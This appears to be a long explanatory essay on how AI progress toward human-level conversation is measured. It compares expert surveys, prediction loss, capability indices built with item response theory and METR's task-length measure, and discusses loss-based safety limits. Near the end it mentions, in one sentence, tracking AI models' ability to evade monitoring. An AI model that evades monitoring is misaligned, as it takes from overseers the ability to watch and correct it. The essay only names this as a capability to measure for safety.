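We can check the estimates for language. At a constant rate, Cardie's 20% implies human-level ability in 2093, and Kautz's 10% implies it in 2196. By 2026 the field would have been 33% of the way there on Cardie's figures and 15% on Kautz's. Yet interrogators were already choosing GPT-4.5 over real people in five-minute typed conversations. Language research covers more than short conversations, so this doesn't prove the field has finished, but a figure of 15% or even 33% would be hard to defend today.

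The experts may still have been right that language programs had come only a tenth of the way by 2016, and the rest may have gone quickly because compute and methods improved together. Nobody can check, because the experts never said what a tenth of the way meant. Kautz also remarked that progress in language had noticeably accelerated in the previous five years, which was a better guide to the next ten than the percentage. Peter Norvig's 2014 report to Hanson was also a better guide. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that deeper question answering still had far to go.

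### Prediction loss as a shared yardstick

Loss looks more promising than opinion, because anyone with the model and the test text can calculate it. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using loss to compare developers and as a basis for shared safety standards. As a first step, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed body of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

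OpenAI's chart also marks what models could do at different losses. GPT-3.5, which conversed fluently, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4 had about 0.91, and the chart places new mathematics at about 0.76.

The steps on this scale are equal in one respect. A fall of 0.01 always means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 1% higher, as a geometric average. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes that probability only about 16% higher. From that figure alone, no one would expect one model to write decent essays and the other to find new mathematics.

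Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying of the chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The Google team behind Meena had come closest, but only for versions of a single chatbot. The chart still doesn't show the loss at which the next ability will appear.

Loss also lacks a known end point. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula includes a floor, but for OpenAI's code that floor could be anywhere below the best model's loss. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 covers 79% of the possible distance if the floor is 0.70, but 47% if it is 0.50. The floor is also the end point for prediction, and a machine may never need to get close to it to talk like a person.

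The Turing test results don't supply an end point for conversation either. No point on OpenAI's loss scale corresponds to parity in conversation, because the pass rate depends so much on things that the loss leaves out. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the exchange between the two companies, GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 and GPT-4.5 about 0.876. With the same brief instructions, GPT-4.5 did somewhat better than GPT-4o in the three-party games, but the persona prompt then doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate without changing its loss.

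### How fast the loss fell, and whether the data are sound

Estimating when models will reach human-level conversation requires a rate of progress as well as a distance, and the rate changed abruptly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a paper for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

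Suppose someone at the start of 2026 had a model with a loss of 0.90 and knew that new mathematics would come at 0.76. The wait would have been more than six years at the old rate and less than a year at the new one. Even with a perfect measure and a known end point, a forecast based on the old rate would have given a badly wrong date.

The change may be weak evidence of how fast the field is moving. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, in about March 2026, got results from two years of research all at once. The larger training runs that followed used computing power that had been available for some time. If that is right, the sudden drop shows when one company overcame its difficulties. Extending either line far into the future would be a mistake.

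OpenAI's chart also plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That would be more useful for the old argument about computing power, since readers can't tell from the published chart whether an improvement came from more compute or a better method.

According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI itself admitted the test text was small. Ord also criticised the choice of text. Recent models train more heavily on code than older ones did, so a test on code may show a greater improvement than a test on ordinary prose would. Ivanov later set out to test this criticism in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*.

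Mowshowitz also raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the text is divided. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and for each the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to 25. If the first divides the passage into 25 tokens and the second into 20 longer ones, their losses are 1.00 and 1.25. The second would look much worse on the chart although it had learned just as much. An uncorrected change to longer tokens could therefore have hidden some progress after GPT-4, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the chart whether it did.

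### Equal losses and unequal abilities

Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, answered Pachocki on 4 December 2026. He published Anthropic's loss curve and argued that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on AI. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared directly.

Kaplan's best evidence is a set of models whose losses and abilities don't match. The figures below are from oaoage, and the last column is Anthropic's version of the capability index.

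| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 was 7% as large as the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 when measured by loss, but more than twice as large when measured by the index. The two measures therefore rank o3 and GPT-4.5 in opposite order, which no change of units can fix. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the mismatch.

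Developers could also change a model's loss without changing what it can do, for instance by adjusting the mix of training text or the format of the test. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite if the test text contains a Z, no matter how capable the model is. A company subject to a limit on loss would have reason to look for subtler tricks of this kind.

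Ivanov estimated how much ability can change at a fixed loss, using 19 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and all of them reason at length before answering. Ivanov measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from that loss and its release date.

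At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. About 52% of their yearly gain would therefore have remained if loss had not changed, though the interval for that share runs from 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result holds for the leading companies' closed models, which is far from certain.

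The study also partly addresses Ord's point about code. Ivanov measured loss separately on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all of it more recent than the models' training data. The three measures agreed closely, and the 52% hardly depended on which one he used. This suggests that the choice of code was not a serious fault, though it doesn't resolve every doubt about OpenAI's small test set.

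Ivanov's formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90), which gives some support to using loss as a measure of distance. But the formula needed the date as well as the loss, and the date stands in for everything developers learned about post-training in those eighteen months. The fitted curve can't be used to predict the methods they will develop next year.

### Combining many tests into one index

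A capability index includes the effects of post-training because it measures what the finished model can do. It also deals with the problem that models outgrow any individual test. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020. Random guessing scores 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating.

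MMLU thus has a known start and a known end. GPT-3 had covered 28% of the distance between them, and GPT-4 had covered 90%. The second figure meant that little was left to do on MMLU after 2023, but it did not measure how far models still were from human ability in general.

Epoch AI's index gets round this by combining many tests, using a method called item response theory. Examiners use the same method to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D:

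$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}.$$

The number a says how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer adjusts all the values of C, D and a together until the formula fits the known results as well as it can. With an invented value of 0.1 for a, two tests would give these scores:

| Capability C | Easier test (D = 130) | Harder test (D = 150) |
|---|---|---|
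| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% |

A model that scores 73% on the easier test and one that scores 27% on the harder test both get a capability of 140, even if neither has taken the other's test. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method places models and tests on one scale and can estimate a score from any subset of the tests. When models score too high on the easier test for it to distinguish them, the harder one is used to compare them.

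The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every C and D leaves the gaps and all the predictions unchanged. Doubling every C and D and halving a also leaves the predictions unchanged. So a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. This alone would not prevent calculating a fraction of a distance on the scale, since Celsius also has an arbitrary zero and unit, and one can still take half the distance between two temperatures.

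The steps on the index count as equal because of the S-shaped curve in its formula, which the index's builder has to choose. The builder could stretch the top of the scale, adjust the curve to match, and fit the same test results exactly as well. Ten points near 130 and ten points near 150 are therefore equal by convention, and no experiment has shown that they represent equal amounts of ability.

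The index also has no natural place for people, because a person's position on it would depend on the choice of tests. A single number for capability works only if whoever does better on the hard tests generally does better on the easy ones too. This holds fairly well among language models, because developers train them in similar ways, but not when people are included. The leading models of March 2026 would have beaten most people on an exam like MMLU, yet they failed almost completely on ARC-AGI-3, which people could solve.

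Different versions of the index don't share a scale either. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the institute. Few results connect the internal tests with the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The scores also have wide margins of error. In the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Ivanov reports that Epoch AI estimates the best models' scores rise by 16.6 points a year, so the interval covers about five months of progress.

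The measures disagree about when progress sped up. On Epoch AI's index, the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. On METR's measure of task length, the rate of progress rose by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI's loss didn't start to fall faster until February 2026, so it gave no sign of the 2024 speedup. The comparison is uneven, because the loss figures come from one company and the index covers many.

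### Measuring by the length of tasks

METR's measure has a more natural unit, the hour, which needs no special convention, and its scale has a true zero. METR collects tasks, many of them in programming, and finds out how long each one takes a skilled person. It runs a model on all of them, fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A result of two hours means the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a professional two hours.

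The fraction of the distance that models have covered depends heavily on whether it is measured in hours or in doublings of task length. Suppose that models have gone from 15-minute tasks to 16-hour tasks, and that the goal is a month of work, or 160 hours. They have covered 10% of the distance in hours, but 64% in doublings (6 of about 9.3). The goal of a month is also arbitrary. People can work on a task for years, so no task length marks the point at which a model has caught up with them.

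An hour of one kind of work may also differ from an hour of another. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* argues that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as looking something up on the web, whereas the long ones also require specialised knowledge, such as how to program machine learning systems. A model that only learned more about machine learning would then seem to have improved at long tasks in general. To measure the effect of length alone, METR would need tasks that differ only in length, and those are hard to find because few two-day programming jobs are just a two-minute job repeated many times.

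By late 2026 METR was also short of tasks hard enough for the best models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. Suppose the longest tasks in the set take 16 hours and a model still succeeds at 80% of them. The 50% point then lies somewhere beyond 16 hours, and the estimate depends on how METR extends the curve of success rate against task length past the longest task. One more success or failure among a handful of long tasks could move the estimate by days.

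Longer tasks would solve this, but they are expensive. To know that a task takes a month, someone has to pay skilled people to spend a month on it, preferably several, since they will work at different speeds. By the time they finish, developers may have released a better model. An easy test of conversation has a similar defect, because once a machine reaches 50%, the test can't show how much harder a test the machine would pass.

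### Tracking change without an end point

People who defend these measures can accept nearly all of this and keep using them. Thermometers were useful for well over a century before Kelvin proposed an absolute temperature scale in 1848. Doctors could tell that a fever was rising without knowing the lowest possible temperature. Similarly, a developer can see from the loss that this year's model predicts better than last year's, and from an index that it passes more tests, without knowing how far the model is from human-level conversation.

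Loss has been a fairly good measure of progress. Lorica observes that it has held up while many tests became obsolete, and that falling loss has gone along with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Raschka stresses that loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, but is struck by how well it still corresponds to how capable models seem in use. Kaplan agrees that one can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which is very useful to a company before an expensive training run.

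Forecasters have also tried to predict results on particular tests. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of predicting how well models will do as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Some methods predict a test score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict an intermediate measure, such as a rating based on people's preferences between models or a single score that sums up many tests, and use it to predict the test score. The team backtested the methods by making forecasts from older results only and comparing them with known later results.

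A forecaster can do all this with an arbitrary zero and even with unequal steps, as long as the relation between the measure and the test score stays stable. Measuring a fraction of the distance requires much more. People can also check whether the stability condition holds, unlike the percentages in Hanson's survey. Stability is still the weak point, because the arrival of reasoning models changed the relation between loss and ability, and a forecast based on older models would have greatly underestimated o3.

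Safety limits can also work without anyone knowing how far they are from human ability. Pachocki proposed that each company adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a certain level. This does require models just below a limit to have roughly similar abilities, and Kaplan's and Ivanov's figures show that they may not. Kaplan would therefore track several measures at once, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

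None of these measures has a stable relation to how people judge a machine in conversation. Someone who knew that GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU could have roughly predicted the 88.7% that GPT-4o scored a year later, but not that GPT-4o would do no better than ELIZA when given brief instructions to pass as human.
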